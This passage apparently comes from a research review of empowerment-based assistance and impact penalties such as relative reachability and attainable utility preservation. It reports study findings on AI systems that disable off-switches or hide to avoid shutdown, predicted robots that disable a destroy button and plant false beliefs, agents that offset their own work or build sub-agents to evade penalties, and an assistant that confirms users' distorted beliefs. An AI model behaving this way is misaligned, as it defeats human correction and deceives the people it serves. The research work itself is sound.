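In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues repeated the block-moving task with their contrastive estimate of effective empowerment. With two blocks, their robot learned more slowly than one using Du and colleagues' method but ended up with similar rewards. On harder versions, with up to ten blocks, Myers and colleagues' robot did much better, and the one using Du and colleagues' method did worse than a robot acting at random. Goal inference also failed on all but the easiest version.

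The next experiment used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated human was a program trained to imitate recorded play, and the assistant took images as input. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Contrastive estimate | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
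| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In one episode, the trained assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, even though another pot was nearly full. In the Cramped Room, an assistant that maximised the older method's proxy did far worse than one acting at random.

Myers and colleagues changed both the quantity, from full to effective empowerment, and the way of estimating it. The older method may therefore have failed because full empowerment is a poor guide in a kitchen, or because variance is a poor proxy for it there. The second explanation is plausible, given how well the method did with few blocks, but telling which is right would require calculating full empowerment exactly in at least one kitchen. No real people took part in these experiments.

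### Completing code for programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested their language-model assistant, which learns to write the predictable part of a program and stop, on competitive programming problems. They trained it on 4,138 problems, each with one attempted solution. A language model wrote these solutions and also simulated the programmer in the tests. In each round, the assistant suggested code, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and added up to 10 tokens. The two had 50 rounds to finish each of 554 new problems.

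The baselines included untrained versions of the same assistants, with and without a limit on suggestion length, and assistants fine-tuned to write the next 10 or 20 tokens of the recorded solutions. The table compares the share of problems solved with the empowerment assistant and with the best baseline.

| Assistant | Gemma-3-27B programmer: empowerment | Gemma-3-27B programmer: best baseline | Llama-3.3-70B programmer: empowerment | Llama-3.3-70B programmer: best baseline |
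|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Only the gap between 21.8 and 19.8 percent is small enough to be sampling error. The experiment also showed that acceptance rate is a poor measure of help. The Llama-70B programmer accepted 54 percent of suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant limited to 10 tokens and solved 15.6 percent of the problems with it. With the empowerment assistant, it accepted 32 percent of suggestions and solved 28.2 percent of the problems.

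Ellis and colleagues therefore also used a discounted pass rate, which multiplies each success by 0.999 raised to the power of 0.1 times the tokens the programmer reads plus 0.5 times the tokens the programmer writes. A programmer who reads 500 suggested tokens and writes 200 scores 0.86 for a correct program. The empowerment assistant had the highest discounted pass rate in all six comparisons.

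Eighteen people then tried the Llama assistant on one of two Python problems. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researchers knew the order. The comparison assistant was the same model without empowerment training, limited to 20 tokens. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the empowerment assistant (p = 0.015, one-sided test). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which is not a statistically significant majority.

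People accepted 8.1 percent of the empowerment-trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent for the baseline, and later deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion instead of 12.9. It also interrupted them less, with about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. Despite the higher acceptance rate, people accepted fewer of its suggestions in total, roughly 17 each compared with 21 for the baseline.

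The suggestions were also about half as long, at 44 characters instead of 82, so people may simply have preferred shorter suggestions. The simulations provide partial evidence against this explanation, because assistants with a 10-token limit solved fewer problems in them. Stopping at hard-to-predict points does seem to help, but it is unclear whether it helps by increasing empowerment. Ellis and colleagues measured preferences, editing and solved problems, but not how much the programmers' choices affected the finished code.

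### Bystanders

Each of these assistants worked with a single person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, first posted in November 2025, Yang and colleagues added a bystander with separate goals to a five-by-five grid of walls and boxes. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained the assistants to maximise either the user's estimated empowerment or progress towards the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

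| What the assistant can do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained on user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's headline range of 27 to 96 percent covers both columns; the range for empowerment alone is 27 to 56 percent. In one layout, an assistant trained on empowerment pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user had nothing to gain from freeing them. The bystander was no worse off than with an assistant that did nothing, so this counts as disempowerment only because the comparison is with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident.

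The estimate behind these results is crude. It tries each of the person's possible first actions and then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random for two more steps. It therefore misses anything that takes longer than three steps to matter, and it doesn't account for how the trained assistant will behave.

Even so, the main fault is in the objective itself. An assistant that calculated and maximised the user's empowerment perfectly would still give the bystander no weight, so it would block the bystander whenever doing so gave the user slightly more control. Yang and colleagues prove that the bystander's empowerment must fall if an assistant makes such trades often enough and its other effects on the bystander don't make up for them. The theorem assumes exact values, so better estimation would not remove the problem.

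An experiment with a different objective supports this. An assistant maximising the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 further layouts. When Yang and colleagues instead trained the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose significantly in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the others. The user earned less reward as a result.

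The estimate affects the size of the rates, and in one case it may have protected the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that assistants trained on empowerment had little to gain from freezing the bystander because the estimate already treated the bystander as moving at random. A better prediction of where the bystander was heading could make freezing worthwhile. Their definition counts any drop in empowerment, however small, so if they applied it without a threshold, noise alone could give an assistant with no real effect a rate near 50 percent. The result in 106 of 110 layouts is therefore stronger evidence than the rates of 43 and 56 percent.

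### A fair aggregate of human power

When people's empowerment is added up, as in that experiment, one person's large gain can outweigh another's loss of everything. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham propose an objective designed to prevent this. They state conditions that a measure of power should meet and derive formulas from those conditions.

The starting point is C, the probability that a person reaches a particular goal, discounted for delay. The robot calculates C for every goal the person might have, using a model of how people with that goal behave. The person's power is then

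I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over the possible goals. Three of the conditions largely determine this form. Adding an unreachable goal must not change a person's power, power over two unconnected parts of life must add up, and reliable control must count for more than unreliable control. The last condition requires ζ to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Ignoring delay, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has 1 bit of power. Someone who has a 50 percent chance of each outcome whatever they do has log₂(0.25 + 0.25), or −1 bit.

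To combine people, the objective uses

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over everyone affected. This follows from conditions such as treating everyone alike and preferring a transfer of power from a stronger person to a weaker one. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1, while 4 bits for one and none for the other give about −0.09. A plain sum would rate the two cases equally. A larger ξ gives more protection to the weakest. If ξ is 3 and everyone has 1 bit, no gain for seven people can justify taking the only bit of an eighth.

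Further formulas combine P over time and over uncertain futures, with penalties for fluctuation and risk. The robot usually picks high-scoring actions, but not always the highest-scoring one, because Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power.

Heitzig and Potham's objective differs from channel capacity most in its model of human behaviour. Capacity never falls when a person gets another option, so a robot maximising it would offer as many as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot accounts for people making more mistakes with long menus. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or about six when β and ζ are both 2. The robot would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time and each step of delay multiplies the value of success by 0.99. Asking once raises the discounted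 chance of getting the intended result from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly.

Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. In a model where people have one button to pause the robot and another to destroy it, the robot usually disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It leaves the pause button working unless people would press it too often. In one numerical example, the limit is about a 1 in 11 chance of a press per step. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another when this would help those people reach their goals. These behaviours follow from the objective itself, so better computation would not prevent them.

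Computing the objective exactly requires working backwards from the end of every possible course of events and calculating a separate value of C for each person, goal and state. If every state of the five-by-five grid with four blocks counts as a possible goal, there are about 70 billion values per person, before allowing for time. The final quantity also has a simple step-by-step formula for only one setting of the parameter that controls aversion to uncertainty.

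Heitzig and Potham have tested the proposal only with proofs and small numerical examples. They leave scalable estimates and experiments to a companion paper, so it is unclear whether a trained assistant would behave as predicted.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (January 2026) took a very different approach in *Who's in Charge?*, studying 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

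This definition concerns outcomes, while empowerment concerns capacities, so the two can give different results. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values has little empowerment in Klyubin and colleagues' sense but is not situationally disempowered. Conversely, if someone asks an assistant to write a public comment and sends it although it misstates their view, Sharma and colleagues would count this as disempowerment, even though the person's options are unchanged because they could still have written their own.

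Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Its ratings fell within one level of human ratings in more than 95 percent of test cases, which is a lenient standard for a four-level scale. The screening step kept almost 90 percent of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any measure.

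The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, found in 0.076 percent of conversations. Typically the assistant confirmed what the user already believed, including elaborate stories of persecution. Moderate or severe potential problems of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development. This difference matters for interpreting Ellis and colleagues' results, which come entirely from programming.

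Signs of actual harm were rarer. The model classified 0.048 percent of conversations as showing that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs, and 0.018 percent as showing that they had taken actions that seemed to conflict with their values. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later wrote that the words had not been their own. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following advice often don't return to the conversation to say so.

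These ratings can't show whether AI assistants reduce people's empowerment, because a transcript records only what people did, not what else they could have done. The study also doesn't include a comparison group who made similar decisions without an assistant. In other conversations, which users had submitted as feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

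In the feedback data, users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. People can evidently like an assistant that distorts their beliefs or takes over their decisions. That 14 out of 18 programmers preferred Ellis and colleagues' assistant is therefore weak evidence that it empowered them.

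## Impact measures as penalties on a few computable quantities

An impact measure penalises an agent for changing the world, rather than rewarding it for increasing a person's empowerment. The penalty is meant to stop a robot carrying a box across a room from breaking a vase on the way. Ideally, the agent does its task without changing anything else people care about.

This ideal cannot be computed directly, because nobody can list everything people care about or compare all the futures that might follow an action with all those that might follow without it. Penalising every physical change would avoid the need for a list, but it gives absurd results. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by mass displaced, killing everyone would have a trivial impact in comparison.

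Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u rewards the task, R penalises impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They cap u but not R, so that no gain on the task can outweigh an unlimited impact. They measure impact against a world in which the AI never turned on.

Almost any action changes the future in some way. If an AI serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits, this might swing a very close election, but the AI could not have predicted it. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare probabilities. They describe the world with billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete list of their values, one possible penalty is

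R = max over V of | P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off) |

The hope is that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of these variables. Calculating R exactly is infeasible, because a billion two-valued variables have 2^1,000,000,000 combinations, a number with about 301 million digits. Armstrong and Levinstein leave it to the AI to estimate R.

This formula can also give far too small a penalty. Suppose a million combinations are equally likely without the AI, and the AI's actions lead to a completely different million. No combination's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is only 0.000001. Adding up the absolute differences would give 2, the largest possible value.

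They also suggest choosing many utility functions and checking that turning the AI on makes little difference to the expected value of any of them. Later researchers also used many goals, but measured how well the agent could still achieve each one.

### Counting reachable states

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from the idea that the worst side effects are irreversible. They define the reachability of state y from state x as the average of γ^N under the best policy for reaching y, where N is the number of steps and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and an unreachable state has 0.

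A simple penalty would be 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. But this takes its maximum value after any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette would then have no further reason to spare the vases. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0 )

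Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x.

Suppose a robot can stand in 100 positions in a room with 8 vases, each intact or broken, which gives 100 × 2^8, or 25,600, states. The robot can break vases but not repair them, and γ is set to 1 to ignore delays. With all the vases intact, it can reach every state. Breaking one vase puts half of the states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. It is 0.75 for two vases and 0.996 for all eight. The penalty rises with each broken vase, but the first adds slightly more than the other seven together because the formula counts states rather than vases.

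Computing the measure exactly requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which means about 655 million pairs of states in this room. Each additional two-state object doubles the states and quadruples the pairs, so a room with 20 such objects has about 10^16 pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is not tractable in environments more complex than gridworlds, and suggest using a set of representative states.

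### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the full set of states with a few auxiliary rewards, each representing a goal the agent might have had. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue these goals. If Qᵢ is the Q-value for auxiliary reward i and ∅ means doing nothing, then

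Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

The agent then maximises the reward for its task minus λ × Penalty / Scale. Scale is the sum of the Q-values after doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary rewards and is considering a shortcut that would knock over a vase and damage a machine.

| Auxiliary reward | Q-value after doing nothing | Q-value after the shortcut | Absolute change |
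|---|---|---|---|
| Handling vases | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Cleaning the floor | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Making widgets | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The penalty is 5, or 0.25 after dividing by the scale of 20. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the robot loses about 0.17 in reward for taking the shortcut.

Now suppose the shortcut also crushes a worker's glasses. The robot doesn't need the glasses to handle vases, clean the floor or make widgets, so the Q-values are still 4, 6 and 5 and the penalty is still 0.25. A robot with perfect Q-values would make the same mistake. This is approximation error, because the proxy leaves out damage to the glasses, which the ideal includes.

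AUP takes much less computation than relative reachability. In the room with 25,600 states, a robot with five actions and 30 auxiliary rewards needs 3.84 million Q-values, less than 1 percent of the number of state pairs. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) still count the need for optimal Q-values among AUP's main limitations. In practice, agents use learned Q-values, which adds another source of error.

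Both measures belong to a family that Krakovna and colleagues call value-difference measures:

d(s; s′) = Σ wₓ f( Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s) )

For relative reachability, x runs over states, Vₓ is the reachability of state x, every weight wₓ is 1/|S|, and f keeps only losses. For AUP, x runs over auxiliary rewards, Vₓ is the most the agent could obtain of reward x, the weights are 1/Scale, and f is the absolute value. If a reward is 1 for reaching one particular state and 0 otherwise, its value is the reachability of that state. AUP is therefore the same as relative reachability when it has one such reward for every state, weights them equally and penalizes only losses.

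Empowerment can stay the same when an agent loses access to one state and gains access to another, so a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the change.

### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, to show how this baseline can go wrong. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. They call this behavior interference.

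The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another case, the belt carries a vase that will fall off and break, and the agent's task is to save it. After the agent has collected its reward, it is still penalised because the vase is intact but would be broken in the baseline. It can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

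To prevent offsetting, where an agent undoes its own work to reduce its penalty, Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. An agent that moves a vase is penalized once for moving it, but not for leaving it alone afterwards.

But comparing single steps misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it is about to break, doing nothing on that step would not save it. In an example from Turner and colleagues, people will shut an agent down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once has a Q-value of 250. Waiting has a Q-value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for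 disabling it is therefore 1, although staying on is worth about 250 more than being shut down.

An agent with a model of the world can correct for this with an inaction rollout. It simulates doing nothing for several steps after the action and after the baseline, then compares the results. One difficulty with rollouts, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, is that an agent considering a jump would have to assume that it does nothing to control its landing.

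Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can give agents too little reason to prevent side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that leaves a house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty and the agent has no reason to do it. With the inaction baseline, in which the door never opened, the agent does have a reason to close it.

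So some offsetting is good, and neither baseline distinguishes good offsetting from bad. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the inaction baseline, with a task reward that discourages bad offsetting, for instance by rewarding the agent for as long as the rescued vase stays intact. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, since it keeps receiving reward after the task is complete. Researchers still disagree about which baseline to use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a 2025 paper on training agents to consider others, uses the stepwise baseline.

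Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and the coffee in it spills. Measured against that baseline, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling the coffee. Lindner and colleagues argue that the baseline should be a safe policy, which is hard to design for tasks that need continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say that the baseline should represent only what happens by default, and that bad outcomes of inaction are not the agent's side effects. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a reference point for measuring impact and a standard for judging performance. Even so, a default that includes a crash is a poor reference point for detecting spilled coffee.

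Chaotic environments are a problem for both inaction baselines. If every movement eventually changes the weather, every movement counts as a large impact, so the agent either stays still or has a penalty too small to prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities, averaged over all the disturbances the agent didn't cause. They knew of no impact measure that did this.

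### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

In the same 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues replace the penalty with a reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. The extra reward is

r(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be to reach state i, and Vᵢ(s) measures how reachable that state is from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, and β sets the importance of future tasks. The probabilities are equal for all states, so an agent that breaks a vase loses reward for every possible task that needs the vase.

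On its own, this reward encourages interference. The agent would take food away from a person about to eat it, because some future task might involve the food. Krakovna and colleagues say that an agent has an interference incentive if, with no current task, it could earn more of the extra reward than it would by following the baseline policy. They give a small example in which the world moves irreversibly from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. With γ = 0.99, the agent gains by preventing the change unless a task in the second state is at least 100 times as likely as one in the first.

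To remove the incentive, they add an imaginary second agent that starts each future task from the baseline state. The real agent earns the reward only when both have reached the goal. If everything is deterministic and the two need n and n′ steps, the reward is γ^max(n, n′). The real agent can therefore lose reward by making a task harder but cannot gain any by making one easier. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the goal is three steps from the baseline state. The real agent earns 0.73 if it starts the task from the baseline state or two steps closer to the goal, but 0.59 if it starts two steps further away.

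Krakovna and colleagues prove that this prevents interference in deterministic worlds, where the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In random worlds the right comparison is less clear. If a person who enters a room knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time, the agent should leave the person alone on those occasions and avoid breaking the vase itself on the others, so it would have to know which case it is in. The exact method also needs a lot of computation, and it ran out of memory in a small puzzle with three boxes and three coins, even though the agent used a sample of only ten future tasks.

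### Losses, gains and other people's options

Relative reachability penalises only losses, while AUP also penalises gains, even harmless ones such as becoming better at a useful task. Turner and colleagues give shutdown as the reason. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides from the people who want to switch it off raises all of its auxiliary Q-values compared with the baseline. A penalty on losses alone would be zero, so it would not discourage the agent from hiding.

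Penalising gains also discourages improvements. In the factory example, a repair that raised the Q-value for making widgets from 9 to 13 would be penalised as much as the damage that lowered it to 5. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The agent might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. No value of λ solves this, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether the waste is harmful. A designer could choose auxiliary rewards that reflect how much people value each outcome, but that brings back the problem of listing what people care about.

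The ideal objective has a similar fault. Lindner and colleagues mention a plant that could remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. People would want this, but an agent that changes nothing they care about outside its task would leave the carbon dioxide in the air. This is specification error, so a better proxy would not remove it.

AUP and relative reachability also depend on what the agent can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options. If a robot changes the code on a door and remembers the new one, it can still go everywhere it could before, so its penalty can be zero even though everyone else is locked out. Unlike the assistants in the previous section, which protected a person's options but neglected bystanders, these methods count even the user's options only if they affect the robot's.

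Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole. An agent penalized for gaining power could build a second agent to gain it instead. The first agent's abilities need not change much, provided it doesn't control the second one. The loophole doesn't help an agent avoid a penalty for losing abilities.

### Setting the weight

If the penalty weight λ is too small, the agent ignores the penalty, and if λ is too large, the agent does nothing. Designers often start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the first useful behaviour may already be dangerous, because the range of λ that makes the agent both useful and safe can be very narrow or empty.

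Suppose that in the factory example the shortcut earns a task reward of 1 with a scaled penalty of 0.25, and a careful route earns 0.9 with a penalty of 0.2. The robot takes the shortcut when λ is below 2, the careful route when λ is between 2 and 4.5, and neither above 4.5. If the careful route's penalty is 0.24 instead, the robot takes the shortcut for every λ below 4 and does nothing above that, so the designer would never see the careful route, however slowly they lowered λ.

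Dividing by the scale lets the designer calculate the penalty in advance for one case. If reaching the goal ends the episode, all the auxiliary Q-values fall to zero, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1. An agent that earns 1 for reaching the goal is left with 1 − λ, so it never reaches the goal if λ is above 1.

Overman and Bayati adjust the weight λ while the agent is running. After each step, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the observed harm on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the acceptable average and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a fully harmful step raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless steps cancel out one fully harmful step. They replace the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. The method limits the long-run average harm, but someone has to observe that harm. The agent may also have to cause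 some harm before λ is high enough, which is a serious limitation if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a strict order of priorities, in which a version of AUP ranks below deferring to people, preserving the off-switch and telling the truth, but above the task. This order avoids the search for λ, but the agent gives up the task whenever it conflicts with low impact. Since the agent may not see the full state, the penalty compares the expected auxiliary values under the agent's beliefs before and after an action.

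### Why random goals might protect the true one

Turner and colleagues found that randomly chosen auxiliary rewards can work, which helps when the designer doesn't know which ones to choose. Their explanation is that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. Breaking a machine makes every goal that needs it harder to achieve, and a robot stuck in a corner is worse at almost everything. An action that leaves the values of several random goals unchanged has therefore probably done little damage to the true goal. In one of their gridworlds, five random rewards were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues would have expected to need an enormous number if the values of different goals were unrelated.

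If the agent can always return to its starting state within k steps and no reward is negative, it can still get at least γ^k of the value that any goal had at the start, by going back and then following the best policy for that goal. With k = 10 and a discount factor γ of 0.996, it loses at most 4 percent. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves a bound based on this kind of reversibility, but notes that agents often cannot avoid irreversible changes.

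Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe an assistance game that could serve as the ideal behind AUP. The agent has a prior over the true reward and learns nothing more until the human reveals it, which happens with probability p at each step. Until then, the best policy maximises

(1 − p) R̄(s) + p V̄(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. R̄ is the average reward in a state under the prior, and V̄ is the average of the best total reward the agent could get from that state once it knows the true reward. The agent's beliefs stay the same until the human speaks, so the problem reduces from a POMDP to an easier MDP. But computing V̄ exactly still requires the right prior and the optimal value of every reward it includes.

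AUP resembles this solution, with a few auxiliary rewards in place of the full prior, but Turner and colleagues did not derive it from the game. The game rewards the agent for gaining abilities, while AUP penalises this. In the game, the human can always reveal the true reward, so there is no danger of the agent using new abilities to prevent correction. When Turner and colleagues scored agents on 1,000 random true rewards, AUP did better than an agent without a penalty on 78 percent of them in one gridworld and 49 percent in another.

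Random rewards may also work less well in large environments. Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and a patient agent can go to any reachable state and stay there. The value it can attain is roughly the highest reward among those states. In a world with 40 states, losing half of them lowers the average value by about 2.4 percent. In the room with 25,600 states, breaking a vase also removes half the states, but the average value falls by only about 0.004 percent, because thousands of good alternatives remain. With γ = 0.996, a one-step delay can lower the value by up to 0.4 percent, so the penalty for breaking the vase could be smaller than the penalty for a harmless movement.

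Random rewards are also hard to learn in large environments, because giving every possible observation its own random number leaves no pattern for a network to find. In their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues instead trained a neural network to compress each observation into one number, and used that number as a single, more structured auxiliary reward.

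## Tests of impact measures, from gridworlds to language-model agents

Most tests of impact measures have used small simulated worlds, where researchers can decide in advance which side effects count. In the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues compared combinations of baselines and penalties in four gridworlds. Two were the sushi restaurant and the conveyor belt that carries a vase. In the third, a box blocks the way to the goal. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out. If it takes a slightly longer route, it can still move the box afterward. In the fourth, an off-switch will stop the agent before it reaches the goal unless the agent disables the switch.

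Besides relative reachability and attainable utility, they tested a simpler penalty they call unreachability, which is based only on the reachability of the baseline state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and a score hidden from the agent measured whether it behaved as the designer wanted.

| Penalty and baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, starting state | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
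| Unreachability, inaction | Passed | Failed if delays count | Failed | Passed |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | Passed | Passed | Failed | Not run |
| Reachability or utility, starting state | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Reachability or utility, inaction, losses only | Passed | Mixed | Passed | Failed |
| Reachability or utility, inaction, all changes | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
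| Reachability or utility, stepwise inaction | Passed | Passed | Passed | Not run |

Agents with the starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt. The unreachability measure passed this test only because the starting state became unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect the agent's choices. It failed in the box world for the same reason, since both routes make the starting state unreachable.

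With the inaction baseline, many agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability avoided this if it counted only losses and ignored delays, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so left no penalty to offset. But the same penalty let the agent disable the off-switch. Agents with an attainable utility penalty that counted only losses sometimes did not put the vase back, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to value estimates that had not converged. If they are right, this penalty still favors putting the vase back, and training error sometimes hid that fault.

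The stepwise baseline did best with relative reachability and attainable utility, but it has no result for the off-switch because its rollout code assumed a deterministic world.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world, 0.98 in the vase world and 0 in the box world. So the first two mostly show that a badly designed penalty can cause new problems, and only the box world shows a penalty preventing damage. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight penalty weights in each case and kept the one with the best hidden score. A designer who lacks that score can't do this, so the passing results show the penalties at their best. The failures are more convincing because they occurred even with the best of the eight weights.

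Even in these tiny worlds, the program only approximated reachability. It began by treating every state as unreachable from every other, and updated its records whenever the agent moved. If the agent had gone from A to B and, at another time, from B to C, the program recorded that C was two steps from A. This assumes that a move that worked once will always work. The approximation probably did little harm here, because the agent had thousands of episodes to explore a small grid. In a large world, most states would remain unvisited, and the penalty for cutting off access to them would be zero. The agent also had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

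### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test out of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. Removing a single cell can therefore destroy a pattern or start a long chain of changes. The SafeLife agent walks around the grid and can add or remove living cells next to it. It earns points for building patterns in marked areas or removing red cells, but none for sparing the green patterns nearby. SafeLife tests whether the agent spares them anyway. Some levels contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

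To score side effects, a program runs each level with the agent and without it. It then continues both versions for 1,000 steps and records how often each square holds a green cell. The score is the earth-mover distance between the two results, the least work needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell one square adds about 0.2 to the score, moving it five squares adds 0.76, and creating or removing a cell adds 1.

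Averaging over many states keeps random variation from counting as damage, much as Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to do by comparing probabilities. Wainwright and Eckersley use the score only for testing. An agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells, a much easier problem than avoiding side effects that nobody has listed.

They also trained agents with a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. In static levels where the agent had to remove patterns, a λ of 1 lowered normalised side effects from 0.27 to 0.19 and task performance from 0.76 to 0.70. In levels with spawners, even a λ of 0.5 raised the disruption of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. The agent cleared away new cells to keep the board as it had been, which is the sushi problem in a larger world. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a λ of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64 to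 6.7 percent without reducing side effects.

### One auxiliary reward in place of many

Relative reachability is infeasible to compute in SafeLife, because a board of 26 by 26 squares would have about 10^203 states even if cells could only be alive or dead. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner and colleagues) tests AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward that no human had chosen.

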